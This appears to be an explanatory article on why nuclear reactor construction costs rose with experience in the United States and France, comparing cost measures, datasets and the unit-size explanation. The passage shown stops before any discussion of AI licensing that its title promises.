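# Negative learning in nuclear power: unit size, regulation or customization, and what it implies for licensing frontier AI

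## What negative learning is and how reactor costs are measured

Negative learning is a rise in the real cost of building each new unit of a technology as its builders gain experience. Economists use the phrase mainly about nuclear power. It appears in the subtitle of energy researcher Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, which both sides of the later debate repeatedly cite.

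Most manufactured goods get cheaper as their makers produce more of them. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 25% with each doubling of installed capacity, according to *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024). Reactors in the United States and France got more expensive. In France the real construction cost per kilowatt of capacity more than tripled between the first and last generations, and in the United States it rose even faster. The French increase is more puzzling because a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors of one basic type, in long series and under stable regulation, and an economist would expect costs to fall under those conditions. Many forecasters still expect nuclear costs to fall as more reactors are built. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant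 construction*, found published projections that assume savings of 1% to 10% for each doubling of nuclear capacity.

### The learning curve

The expectation goes back to the aircraft industry. In 1936 T. P. Wright showed that the labor needed to build an airframe fell by a steady proportion each time cumulative output doubled. In its usual form the relation is

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units built so far, C(x) is the cost of the latest one, and b sets how steeply cost changes. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether the doubling runs from one unit to two or from fifty to a hundred. The learning rate is the percentage saved per doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b).

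*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives a learning rate of 20% for Wright's airplanes. At that rate, each doubling multiplies cost by 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. At a learning rate of −20%, each doubling multiplies cost by 1.2, so b is about −0.26. The second unit costs 120, the fourth 144 and the eighth about 173. A learning rate can't reach 100%, because the product would then be free, but it can fall below −100%. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate −115% for the American reactor fleet, meaning that cost multiplied by 2.15 with every doubling of capacity.

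"Negative learning" always means that costs went up, but signs cause some confusion in this literature. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) writes the exponent as plus b, so b is negative when costs fall. The 2024 paper on the energy transition calls the solar curve "strongly negative" because it slopes downward.

The rate also depends on the unit of experience. Early studies counted finished items, but energy analysts later switched to megawatts. Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, calculated the rate both ways for the same reactors. The American rate is −76% by cumulative capacity and −148% by number of reactors, and the French rates are −28% and −32%. Because reactors were getting bigger, capacity doubled more times than the number of reactors did. Counting reactors spreads the same cost increase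 over fewer doublings, which makes the rate steeper. Two published rates for nuclear power that look far apart may therefore describe much the same history.

### What counts as the cost of a reactor

Construction and financing make up about 80% of the total cost of nuclear power, according to *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables?* (2023). Analysts usually divide a plant's construction cost by its electrical capacity to get a cost per kilowatt, which lets them compare plants of different sizes.

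The most common measure of a reactor's cost is the overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest during construction. World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power*, an industry reference, attributes about 80% of the overnight cost to engineering, procurement and construction. Roughly 70% of that share is direct costs, meaning equipment, materials and the labor to install them. The other 30% is indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and support labor, which are not tied to any single physical component. The rest of the overnight cost covers contingencies and the owner's expenses, including land and licenses.

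Real plants take years to build, and the owner pays interest on borrowed money long before the plant earns anything. The cost therefore depends heavily on the lead time, which runs from the start of construction to grid connection or commercial operation. Inflation matters too, because a dollar bought more in 1970 than in 1985.

An invented example shows how much the choice of cost measure can affect the result. A utility builds a 900-megawatt reactor in five years and later a 1,300-megawatt reactor in ten. The general price level doubles between the two projects. The real interest rate is 6% a year, and the average dollar is outstanding for half the lead time.

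| Measure | Earlier plant | Later plant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plant, overnight, money of the day | $1.80 billion | $4.94 billion | +174% |
| Per kilowatt, overnight, money of the day | $2,000 | $3,800 | +90% |
| Per kilowatt, overnight, corrected for inflation | $2,000 | $1,900 | −5% |
| Per kilowatt, with interest, corrected for inflation | $2,310 | $2,540 | +10% |

The change in cost between the same two plants is a near-tripling, a slight fall or a modest rise, depending on the measure. Researchers have disagreed most about the last two rows. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) used overnight costs to separate what is intrinsic to the technology from the effects of interest rates and schedules. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016)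 answered that there is no economic basis for comparing reactors without the cost of capital and the construction time, because slow on-site construction is inherent to reactors. In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues point out that by Lovering's own account interest averaged 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor.

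Both sides have a point because the two measures serve different purposes. Overnight cost better shows what changed on the building site, while cost with interest is closer to what the buyer pays. Interest costs can rise because a country's interest rates jump, which is unrelated to its reactors, or because the lead time doubles, which may well be due to the reactors themselves. The table applies one fixed real interest rate to every plant, which keeps the effect of delay but removes the effect of differences in interest rates.

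Correcting for inflation also requires choosing a price index. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, the longer report behind the 2010 article, Grubler (2009) used the French GDP deflator, which covers prices across the whole economy, and found a steep rise. He also compared the French figures with the Handy-Whitman index, which tracks construction costs in the American utility industry. The two moved closely together from 1975 to 1990, and only the last four reactors stood well above the index, by about 35%. Measured against this index, most of the French rise before 1990 disappears. The rise was still real for the people who paid for it, but the comparison suggests that much of it resembled increases in construction costs elsewhere. An index of construction costs, however, may already contain some of the escalation that researchers want to explain.

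Cost totals also depend on which expenses are counted. Koomey and colleagues object that the French national audit office put the cost of the country's reactor fleet at €73 billion by leaving out €10 billion of engineering, labor and pre-operating charges. With those charges and the full interest included, the total is €106 billion. Such an omission lowers the reported level of costs, but it affects the trend only if the omitted share grew over time.

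Gilbert and colleagues note that writers use "cost escalation" both for a rise in cost from one plant to the next and for a single plant's overrun beyond its budget. If every plant in a program finished 50% over budget at the same final cost, the program's cost forecasts would be badly wrong, but there would be no negative learning.

### Reactors, builders and repetition

All 58 French reactors, and many of the American ones, are pressurized water reactors. Nuclear fuel heats water kept under high pressure so that it doesn't boil, and this water heats a second loop, where steam forms and drives a turbine. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so the cooling systems have to work even in a badly damaged plant. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from an American think tank, lists this requirement as a major contributor to cost. The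 containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, keeps radioactive material in during an accident and protects the reactor from impacts such as an aircraft crash.

The architect-engineer is the firm that designs the plant around the reactor and coordinates construction. It is not necessarily the company that makes the reactor. American utilities commonly hired architect-engineers on a cost-plus basis, paying whatever the work cost plus a fee. EDF did this work with its own engineers.

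Grubler describes investment in reactors as "lumpy", meaning that it comes in large, expensive, indivisible units. The opposite is granularity, and the standard example is solar panels, which a buyer can order by the ten or the ten million. This affects the learning curve because lumpy technologies go through fewer doublings of output. In Healey's data, the French program grew from 3 reactors to 56, a little over four doublings, whereas a panel factory may complete that many in its first weeks. Koomey and colleagues draw a related distinction between returns to unit scale, the savings from bigger units that reactor builders counted on, and returns to manufacturing scale, the savings from making more units.

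Standardization means building the same design repeatedly. Customization, its opposite, means differences in design, site work or builder between plants that could have been alike. Marcel Boiteux, EDF's chief executive in the 1970s, kept to a simple rule for standardization, which was to hold all of the engineers' improvements for the next series and change nothing in the current one. A lumpy technology can still be standardized, as French reactors were for a time. Standardization is also a matter of degree. Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that American plants with the same reactor model were not identical, because the buildings and systems around the reactor could differ.

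### The two-step license and the backfit

American utilities needed two approvals for the reactors they built in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The first was a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, before 1975, its predecessor. The application contained a preliminary design, a preliminary safety analysis and an environmental report. According to the NRC, the permit allowed the utility to build the plant but not to run it. The utility applied for an operating license as construction neared completion. Each step was a legal proceeding in which opponents could contest the plant (Lochbaum 2014, *Nuclear Licensing*).

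Under this arrangement, a utility could start building before the design was finished, and the regulator did not fully settle the safety questions until the end. Delays at that stage are expensive because interest accrues on the money already spent. An owner who has spent $2,000 per kilowatt and borrows at 6% loses another $120 per kilowatt for each year the plant stands idle. The project also pays by the day for thousands of workers and costly equipment, according to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018). In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, the combined license, which grants permission to build together with conditional permission to operate (NRC, *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*).

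A backfit is a change to a licensed plant, finished or under construction, that is required by a new safety rule or a new NRC staff interpretation of an old one. The legal definition, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, covers modifications and additions to a plant's systems, structures, components or design. Under the version of the rule that the NRC adopted in 1988, the agency does not consider economic cost when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

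### A cost trend is not a learning effect

The phrase "negative learning" conflates three questions that need different evidence. Did real costs rise as the number of reactors grew? Did the experience of building them cause the rise? Or did experience lower costs as usual, while other causes raised them by more?

A learning curve fitted to construction costs shows only whether costs rose, not why. Suppose that with each doubling of cumulative experience, practice alone cuts cost by 10%, while bigger reactors, stricter rules and altered designs together add 30%. Cost is then multiplied by 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17, which gives a learning rate of −17% even though workers were steadily getting better at their jobs.

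Grubler defined negative learning as costs that increase with accumulated experience, and he blamed scale and complexity, not practice. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, a coauthor's summary of the Lovering study, attacks the idea that people get worse at a task the more they do it, but hardly anyone in the debate believes that. People disagree over whether rising costs come with the technology or with the institutions that build it. Eash-Gates and colleagues prefer the term "worsening despite doing" to "negative learning" when they write about falling labor productivity. They use it for problems such as low morale that did not originate in construction work but that experience failed to offset.

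Isolating the learning effect requires comparing successive plants that are otherwise alike, and two studies that tried this reached different results. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2015) found that the move to larger reactors in France raised costs, but that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four most widely built standard designs in the United States separately and found that costs rose within each. The French result is good evidence that learning can occur in reactor construction, while the US result is weaker evidence that it did not, because plants of the same design still differed outside the reactor and their builders faced changing rules.

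Healey adjusted for unit size statistically, subtracting the savings that larger units should have brought. This changed the French learning rate only from −28% to −30%. The adjusted rate still mixes learning with regulation, redesign and everything else that changed in those years.

Three explanations compete for the rise:

- **Unit size:** larger reactors were so much more complex and slower to build that they lost the savings their designers expected from scale.
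- **Safety regulation:** new rules added material, labor and delay, above all when the regulator applied them to plants already under construction, which the think tank AEI calls the best-documented driver of the American increase.
- **Customization:** utilities, vendors and architect-engineers kept changing the plants, so nobody built the same one often enough to get good at it.

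## How much construction costs rose in the United States and France

The real cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose by a factor of roughly 7 to 11 in the United States and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 in France, depending on which reactors one compares. Many accounts still report that French costs more than tripled, because the best-known estimate before 2012 was a 3.5-fold increase. That estimate came from an indirect calculation that worked fairly well for the early reactors but badly for the last four.

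### Grubler's estimate from yearly spending

When Grubler studied the French program in 2009, he could not look up what individual reactors had cost. Two official reports gave total spending on reactor construction in each year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency published each reactor's construction start and grid connection dates. Grubler used these dates to spread each reactor's capacity over the years of its construction. He then added up the capacity assigned to each year and divided that year's spending by it.

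In a hypothetical example, a 900-megawatt reactor takes five years to build, and EDF spends 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the money in successive years. The reactor then counts as 90 megawatts of construction in the first year and 360 in the third. If the megawatts counted this way for all reactors under construction total 5,000 in a given year, and EDF spends 25 billion francs that year, the estimated cost is 5,000 francs per kilowatt.

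Grubler ran the calculation 24 ways, combining two spending records, three definitions of when a reactor is finished and four assumptions about how spending rises and falls during construction. In his preferred version, the cost per kilowatt in constant 1998 francs rose from 4,200 in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. His estimate for the last four reactors, built at Chooz and Civaux to the French N4 design, was 14,500. Across all 24 versions, the last reactors cost between 3 and 4.2 times as much as the first.

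All the versions behind that narrow range share a weakness. Grubler considered the method reasonable only for 1974 to 1990, when on average at least one gigawatt of capacity was under construction. Outside those years, he was dividing spending by just 0.1 or 0.2 gigawatts. An extra billion francs of spending adds 1,000 francs per kilowatt when the divisor is one gigawatt. When it is 0.1 gigawatts, the same spending adds 10,000 francs per kilowatt, which is more than the whole fleet's average of about 7,300 by Grubler's totals.

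He also had this problem at the start of the program. The first reactors looked implausibly expensive if he assumed that spending on them began on the official construction date, so he moved the start of spending back by a year. For the end of the program, he used a simple average of all the years after 1990 as the cost of the N4.

This method suited the N4 particularly badly. The two Chooz reactors took 12 years to reach their first chain reaction and another three to four years to enter commercial operation. Grubler's preferred version treats a reactor as finished at grid connection, so any later spending on repairs and completion was spread over almost no capacity. This probably explains part of the overestimate, though nobody can work out the exact share from yearly totals.

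### The audit office's figures

In May 2011 the French prime minister asked the Cour des Comptes, the national audit office, to report on the costs of nuclear power. The results, which the Cour des Comptes' *The costs of the nuclear power sector* (2012) summarizes, drew on EDF's accounts and made it possible to compare actual construction costs. The office reported them for pairs of reactors on the same site. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque reprinted all 29 pairs in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, including these six:

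| Pair of reactors | Year | Capacity (MW) | Cost per MW (million 2010 euros) | Multiple of Fessenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fessenheim 1 and 2 | 1978 | 1,780 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Tricastin 3 and 4 | 1981 | 1,840 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Paluel 1 and 2 | 1985 | 2,580 | 1.53 | 1.8 |
| Belleville 1 and 2 | 1988 | 2,620 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| Chooz 1 and 2 | 2000 | 2,910 | 1.64 | 2.0 |
| Civaux 1 and 2 | 2002 | 2,945 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

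Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that Grubler's estimates were quite accurate for the first French reactors and too high for the later ones. The cost per megawatt rose by a factor of about 1.5 from the first pair of reactors to the last.

The published average annual increases are 8.97% for Grubler's estimates and 3.76% for the audit figures, both higher than the totals imply. A 1.5-fold increase over the 24 years from Fessenheim to Civaux is only 1.7% a year. The published rates are probably averages of year-to-year changes, which exceed the compound rate when costs jump up and down.

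The factor of 1.5 also depends heavily on Civaux being the last pair. Chooz, which has the same reactor design and came two years earlier, cost twice as much per megawatt as Fessenheim. The choice of first pair matters less, because the other two pairs in the first series cost only slightly more than Fessenheim. Costs also did not climb steadily in between. Tricastin 3 and 4, which entered the record in 1981, already cost 1.5 times as much as Fessenheim, but a pair of the same type at Gravelines that entered the record that year cost almost the same as Fessenheim.

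Comparing averages is more reliable than comparing single pairs of reactors. The three pairs of the first series averaged €0.87 million per megawatt and the two N4 pairs averaged €1.44 million, about 1.65 times as much. This comparison is also the closest to Grubler's, which compared the earliest reactors with an average for the N4. His factor of 3.5 was therefore about double what the accounts support.

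The small divisor after 1990 can't explain the whole discrepancy, because the two records seem to diverge earlier. Grubler's estimates rose by more than 40% between 1984 and 1990. In the audit figures, the average cost of the 1,300-megawatt pairs fell from €1.29 million per megawatt for those dated 1985 to 1987 to €1.19 million for those dated 1988 to 1992. The comparison is rough, because Grubler's years refer to construction and the audit years to completion, and his later years include early work on the N4.

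Interest also explains some of the difference. Grubler's spending totals included interest during construction, but the audit figures for each pair do not. Average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the N4. At a real interest rate of 6%, and assuming the average franc was outstanding for half the construction period, interest adds about 17% to the cost of the first series and 36% to the cost of the N4. Including it raises the factor of 1.65 to about 1.9, which is still far below 3.5.

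The pair costs also leave out engineering and pre-operating expenses, as Dessus (2012) points out in *L'EPR*. The Cour des Comptes published costs that include engineering for three of the pairs: €1.07 million per megawatt at Fessenheim, €2.06 million at Chooz and €1.37 million at Civaux. Including engineering does not make the French trend steeper, since Chooz still cost 1.9 times as much as Fessenheim and Civaux only 1.3 times as much.

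### The American record

Researchers could study American costs reactor by reactor well before the French audit. Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, compiled costs for 99 reactors. Busbar cost is the cost of electricity as it leaves the plant, so it includes construction, fuel and operation. Koomey and Hultman used the historical record to test forecasts for the next generation of plants, and argued that forecasts far from the historical median need more justification. Several forecasts of the time were far below the median on construction cost, building time and operating expenses.

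Reactors in this American sample took an average of 108 months to build, compared with 76 in France, according to Grubler. About three-quarters of French reactors took less than seven years, compared with fewer than 35% of the American ones.

Overnight cost rose much more in the United States than in France. According to IFP, American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, gives a range from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque put the last American reactor at seven times the cost of the first. These multiples differ partly because they use different first and last plants, as with Chooz and Civaux in France, but even the lowest is more than three times the highest French multiple.

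Costs varied widely among plants built in the same period, which a national trend line doesn't show. Lovering and colleagues point to St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The most expensive American plants of that era cost about three and a half times as much. French costs varied less, but among the three pairs of reactors in the 1981 audit figures, all of one type, the most expensive still cost 46% more per megawatt than the cheapest. The cost of one or a few plants is therefore weak evidence about a national trend.

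### What a learning rate of −115% means

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the learning rate of −115% for the American fleet from the overnight costs of 107 plants. This rate corresponds to an exponent of about 1.1 in the learning-curve formula, which means that cost per kilowatt rose slightly more than in proportion to the total capacity built.

A fleet that grows from 12.5 to 100 gigawatts doubles three times. At this rate, a plant that cost $1,000 per kilowatt at the start would cost $2,150 after the first doubling, about $4,600 after the second and $9,900 after the third. This increase is close to the ninefold rise that IFP reports.

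France's cumulative nuclear capacity grew from about 2.7 gigawatts at the middle of the first reactor series to about 60 at the middle of the last, or nearly four and a half doublings. Spreading the total cost increase evenly over those doublings gives a rough learning rate of −32%, meaning costs rose about 32% per doubling, if costs rose by Grubler's factor of 3.5. The factor of 1.65 from the audit figures gives about −12%.

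| Record | Learning rate, by capacity | After one doubling (start = 100) | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Eash-Gates and colleagues | −115% | 215 | 462 | 994 |
| United States, Healey | −76% | 176 | 310 | 545 |
| France, from Grubler's factor of 3.5 | −32% | 132 | 174 | 230 |
| France, from the audit figures | −12% | 112 | 125 | 140 |

Both American rates use cumulative capacity, yet after three doublings one implies a cost nearly twice as high as the other. A fitted rate depends on which plants and cost series the researcher includes. The fitting method also matters, because a single curve has to represent plants whose costs differ by a factor of three. Both fits show that American costs rose steeply, but the last two digits of −115% mean little.

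Among the four standard American reactor designs that Eash-Gates and colleagues examined, the first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth. The rise in costs therefore does not come from averaging different designs together.

### The dispute over the seven-country study

The researchers discussed so far worked mostly on the United States and France. In 2016 Lovering and colleagues argued that this evidence was incomplete, because the main studies of the two countries covered only 26% of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. Their dataset covered 349 reactors, or 58% of the total, in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that there is "no inherent cost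 escalation trend associated with nuclear technology."

Lovering and colleagues describe the United States as an outlier, where costs and building times rose sharply for plants under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They also extended the American record back to the demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s and the "turnkey" plants of 1964 to 1967, which vendors sold complete at a fixed price. Overnight costs fell within both of these early groups.

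Two groups of critics replied, and both objected to using overnight costs, for the reasons given earlier. Koomey and colleagues also objected to including the early reactors. They argued that demonstration plants, with capacities of tens of megawatts or a couple of hundred at most, were a poor guide to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt reactor after 1970. The turnkey plants were larger, at 600 to 800 megawatts, but were unusual in other ways.

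They also accused the French audit office of arbitrarily cutting EDF's reported interest from €23 billion to €13 billion, in addition to the engineering and other charges missing from the pair costs. They criticized Lovering and colleagues for plotting all the countries together and for not releasing the dataset. They argued that the study's graphs contradict its conclusion, because costs in the modern era appear to fall only in South Korea, where the figures came from the nuclear utility and were not independently audited.

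Gilbert and colleagues noted that, by Lovering's own calculations, interest could make up 12% to 54% of a plant's upfront cost, and that Lovering's study ignored cost overruns. In Gilbert's sample of 180 reactors, the median project finished 65% over budget, and more than 97% of projects had some overrun. They also criticized Lovering's study for not adjusting for differences in wages, material prices and exchange rates, which makes it hard to isolate a trend caused by the technology itself.

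Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that the critics were confusing learning curves, which describe improvement through practice, with experience curves, which plot total cost against cumulative output, whatever causes the cost to change. They said the critics were also confusing the trend in actual costs with the gap between a plant's budget and its final cost. They argued that financing conditions vary so much between countries and decades that including interest would overwhelm any trend in construction costs.

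They also accused the critics, with some justification, of defining "demonstration" and "commercial" differently for different technologies. Koomey and colleagues wanted to leave out early reactors but complained that the study's comparison with solar power omitted the steep price declines of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. They argued that early solar modules resembled today's, whereas early reactors did not resemble later ones. That distinction is reasonable for a 50-megawatt demonstration plant, but much less so for an 800-megawatt turnkey reactor.

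### Which objections change the American and French trends

Including interest makes both increases larger. For France it raises the factor from about 1.65 to 1.9, as calculated above. The effect is larger in the United States, where building times grew more. Pielke reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, and that the same reactor types routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. At the same 6% real interest rate, interest adds about 13% to the cost of a plant that takes 50 months and 53% to the cost of one that takes 175, so a ninefold rise in overnight cost becomes a twelvefold rise in total cost.

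Using a single interest rate also avoids the difficulty Lovering and colleagues raised in their reply. That difficulty is a good reason not to compare actual financing costs between countries such as India and West Germany, but a weaker reason to ignore construction time within one country.

The early reactors have little effect on the American rise after the late 1960s, but they can change a fitted learning rate considerably. A learning curve gives every doubling of cumulative construction the same width on the horizontal axis, so a handful of small demonstration plants can take up half the axis and flatten the fitted line. Anyone who quotes a single American learning rate should state which reactor it starts from. Koomey and colleagues have the better argument for estimating what happened to large commercial plants.

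The criticism of the French data affects the total cost much more than the trend. According to the audit office's own figures, the missing engineering costs do not steepen the increase. The missing €10 billion of interest could steepen it if most of that interest came from the late N4 reactors, but their two sites account for only 5.9 of the fleet's 62.5 gigawatts. Even on the extreme assumption that half of the disputed interest came from them, it would add about €0.85 million per megawatt. That would bring the N4 to roughly 2.6 times the cost of the first series before counting the remaining interest, still well below 3.5.

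Adjusting for wages and material prices would probably weaken the critics' position because it would flatten the trend, as adjusting with the Handy-Whitman index does for France. The objection about overruns doesn't directly concern either trend.

The complaint about undisclosed data is also much weaker now that Lovering and colleagues offer their cost data for download. It never mattered much for the United States or France, where other researchers had compiled costs independently or could consult the audit office's report. It matters more for South Korea, whose declining costs are the main evidence for the claim that reactors don't inherently tend to get more expensive.

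## The case that large unit size caused it

Utilities in the United States and France built ever larger reactors because they expected a big plant to cost less per kilowatt than a small one. According to the unit-size explanation, which Grubler reached by studying France, the larger units instead raised costs because they gave builders few chances to learn and made each project slow and complex.

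Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, makes the claim more bluntly. In *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) he blames negative learning on "dumb scale-up", meaning attempts to scale up something that does not scale easily, such as big nuclear plants. His example is Monju, a Japanese reactor project whose staff kept discovering that the work would be harder, slower and more expensive than they had thought. The example is imperfect because it shows an overrun within one project, not negative learning between plants.

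### Why builders learn slowly from large units

The simplest reason is that a country needs fewer units when each one is large. Suppose it wants 100 gigawatts of capacity. If it builds 1-gigawatt reactors, it needs 100, which takes about 6.6 doublings of the number built. If it builds 1-kilowatt solar panels, it needs 100 million, which takes about 26.6 doublings. If each doubling cuts cost by 10%, the last reactor costs about 50% as much as the first, and the last panel about 6% as much as the first.

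These percentages don't show which technology ends up cheaper, because the first panel may cost far more per kilowatt than the first reactor. The example also measures experience in units built. If experience were measured in gigawatts and both programs started from the same capacity, they would go through the same number of doublings.

Large units also take so long to build that utilities learn from them late. EIA's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 report from the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, covers 75 American plants. Utilities began 11 of them in 1966 and 1967. These took an average of 91 months to reach commercial operation, so a typical one started running in about 1974. By the end of 1973, utilities had begun another 45 of the 75.

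The cost forecasts in the same report suggest how far behind the utilities were. Those that started plants in 1974 and 1975 expected an average overnight cost of $615 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, almost exactly the $623 that plants started in 1966 and 1967 had cost. The new plants ended up costing about $2,350. The match between the forecast and the earlier cost may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if planners were relying on eight-year-old experience.

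Small products give their designers quicker feedback. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020) point out in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* that makers of small units can introduce improvements often and abandon a bad design early, and can still get economies of scale by building bigger factories or bigger solar and wind parks. They also argue, following earlier work by Dahlgren and colleagues, that cheap automation has weakened a traditional advantage of big units, their lower need for labor per unit of capacity.

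Where the work happens matters too. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) describes products that consist of identical basic units from the start. A solar panel is made of repeated cells, an array of repeated panels and a solar farm of repeated arrays. Factories make the basic unit in large numbers, and problems tend to stay inside a single module instead of spreading through the project. By contrast, engineers tailor most nuclear plants to their individual settings.

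Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the theory by comparing budgets with final costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types. On average, the 41 solar projects finished 1% over budget and the 196 nuclear projects finished 120% over. More than half of the nuclear projects exceeded their budgets by at least 50%. This is strong evidence that nuclear costs are hard to predict, but not that they rise with experience. The overruns follow size only loosely. Fossil-fuel power stations are large too, yet their average overrun is only 18%, while IT projects, which involve no heavy construction, average 73%.

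The last mechanism is scaling up too early. Healey describes a common pattern in which engineers work out a technology's faults in small units before building much bigger ones. Builders of flue-gas desulfurization equipment, which removes sulfur from the exhaust of coal plants, skipped most of the first stage. Their costs rose by about 27% per doubling of capacity from 1969 to 1986, then fell by about 15% per doubling from 1986 to 2005. Healey suggests that costs rose at first because builders scaled up very fast and had to correct design faults in large, expensive units.

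Reactor builders also scaled up quickly. American vendors went from demonstration plants of 200 megawatts or less to 1,000-megawatt reactors in little more than a decade. In France, the first pair of 1,300-megawatt reactors, at Paluel, are listed under 1985 in the cost data. French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, so EDF probably started the pair by 1979, when at most three pairs of 900-megawatt reactors were complete.

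Coal units also grew much larger, but over a much longer period than nuclear units did. The average capacity of a new coal unit rose from 14.5 megawatts in 1913 to 467 megawatts in 2000. In Healey's data, coal plants got cheaper with experience only in the decades when units grew fastest. Large size alone therefore does not make a power plant more expensive, and the pace of scaling up may have raised nuclear costs more than size itself did.

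### Unit size and learning rates across technologies

Sweerts and colleagues looked for a general relationship between unit size and learning. They collected published learning rates for 41 energy technologies and estimated the capacity of a single unit of each. Learning rates averaged 20% for the 18 technologies that use energy (such as appliances and vehicles), 14% for the 11 that store it and 10% for the 12 that supply it.

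A line fitted through all 41 technologies shows the learning rate falling by 1.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in unit size. On this line, technologies smaller than 10 kilowatts have rates above 17%, and those larger than 100 megawatts have rates below 11%. If two technologies start at the same cost and the total capacity of each grows from one megawatt to one million megawatts, the one with a learning rate of 11% ends up more than four times as expensive as the one with a rate of 17%.

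Unit size accounts for only 22% of the variation in learning rates, so it is a poor guide to any particular technology. Sweerts and colleagues warn that the original studies calculated learning rates in different ways, and that fitting the three groups separately raises doubts about comparing them. Appliances are small and improve quickly, but the way companies make and sell them may explain that improvement as much as their size does.

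Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found a somewhat closer relationship, with unit size accounting for 33% of the variation in learning rates in their sample. The figure was the same when they removed the savings from building larger units and counted experience in units instead of capacity. Without these adjustments, a technology could seem to benefit from learning when its units were only getting bigger.

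Both studies support the claim that large technologies have lower learning rates, but neither predicts that their costs should rise. Extending Sweerts and colleagues' line to a 1-gigawatt reactor gives a learning rate of about 9.5%, which means costs would still fall. The line reaches a learning rate of zero only at a unit capacity of about two million gigawatts, far more than the capacity of all the world's power plants combined.

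The data on 41 technologies include nuclear power, but the lowest learning rate among them is −2%, for pumped hydroelectric storage, so they can't include the American or French record, where the rates are much lower. Wilson and colleagues do show negative rates for nuclear power, and call it an outlier, along with flue-gas desulfurization. Some factor other than size pushed reactor costs well above what size would predict.

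### From size to complexity to delay

Too little learning can at worst leave costs flat, so supporters of the unit-size case also have to explain why costs rose. They argue that as vendors and utilities gained experience, they designed bigger reactors, which were more complex. The complexity lengthened construction, and the delays raised costs. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* credits the analyst Mark Cooper with naming this the Bupp-Derian-Komanoff-Taylor hypothesis, after earlier critics of nuclear economics.

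The evidence that larger units are more complex is mostly indirect. Wilson and colleagues found that more expensive technologies have many more parts, but they counted parts only in products that use energy, not in power plants. The evidence about delay is better because researchers know how long each reactor took to build.

EIA estimated how unit size, construction time and cost were related across 67 American reactors. Among plants that took equally long to build, a reactor 25% larger cost 12% less per kilowatt, close to what engineering models predicted. But a reactor 25% larger also took 18% longer to build, and the extra time was associated with a 22% higher overnight cost.

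Suppose an 800-megawatt reactor costs $1,000 per kilowatt. Scaling it up to 1,000 megawatts would lower the cost to $880 per kilowatt if construction took no longer. But the longer construction time adds 22%, which brings the cost to about $1,070, or 7% more than the smaller reactor.

Overnight cost excludes interest, so the 22% must have other causes. EIA suggests several ways a longer project uses more labor and materials. Managers may have to keep workers on site with nothing to do, or lay them off and pay to hire replacements. Morale and productivity suffer when a project keeps slipping. A plant that takes longer to build is also more likely to face new safety rules that force workers to redo finished work. The agency could not measure these causes separately, so it used construction time as a stand-in for all of them. It cautions that shortening the schedule would not lower costs unless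 the underlying problems also went away.

### Conflicting estimates of the effect of size

Economists usually express the effect of size as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in cost per kilowatt when a reactor is 1% larger. A negative elasticity means larger reactors are cheaper per kilowatt. The direct effect is the elasticity for reactors with the same construction time, while the net effect also includes the cost of the extra time larger reactors take to build.

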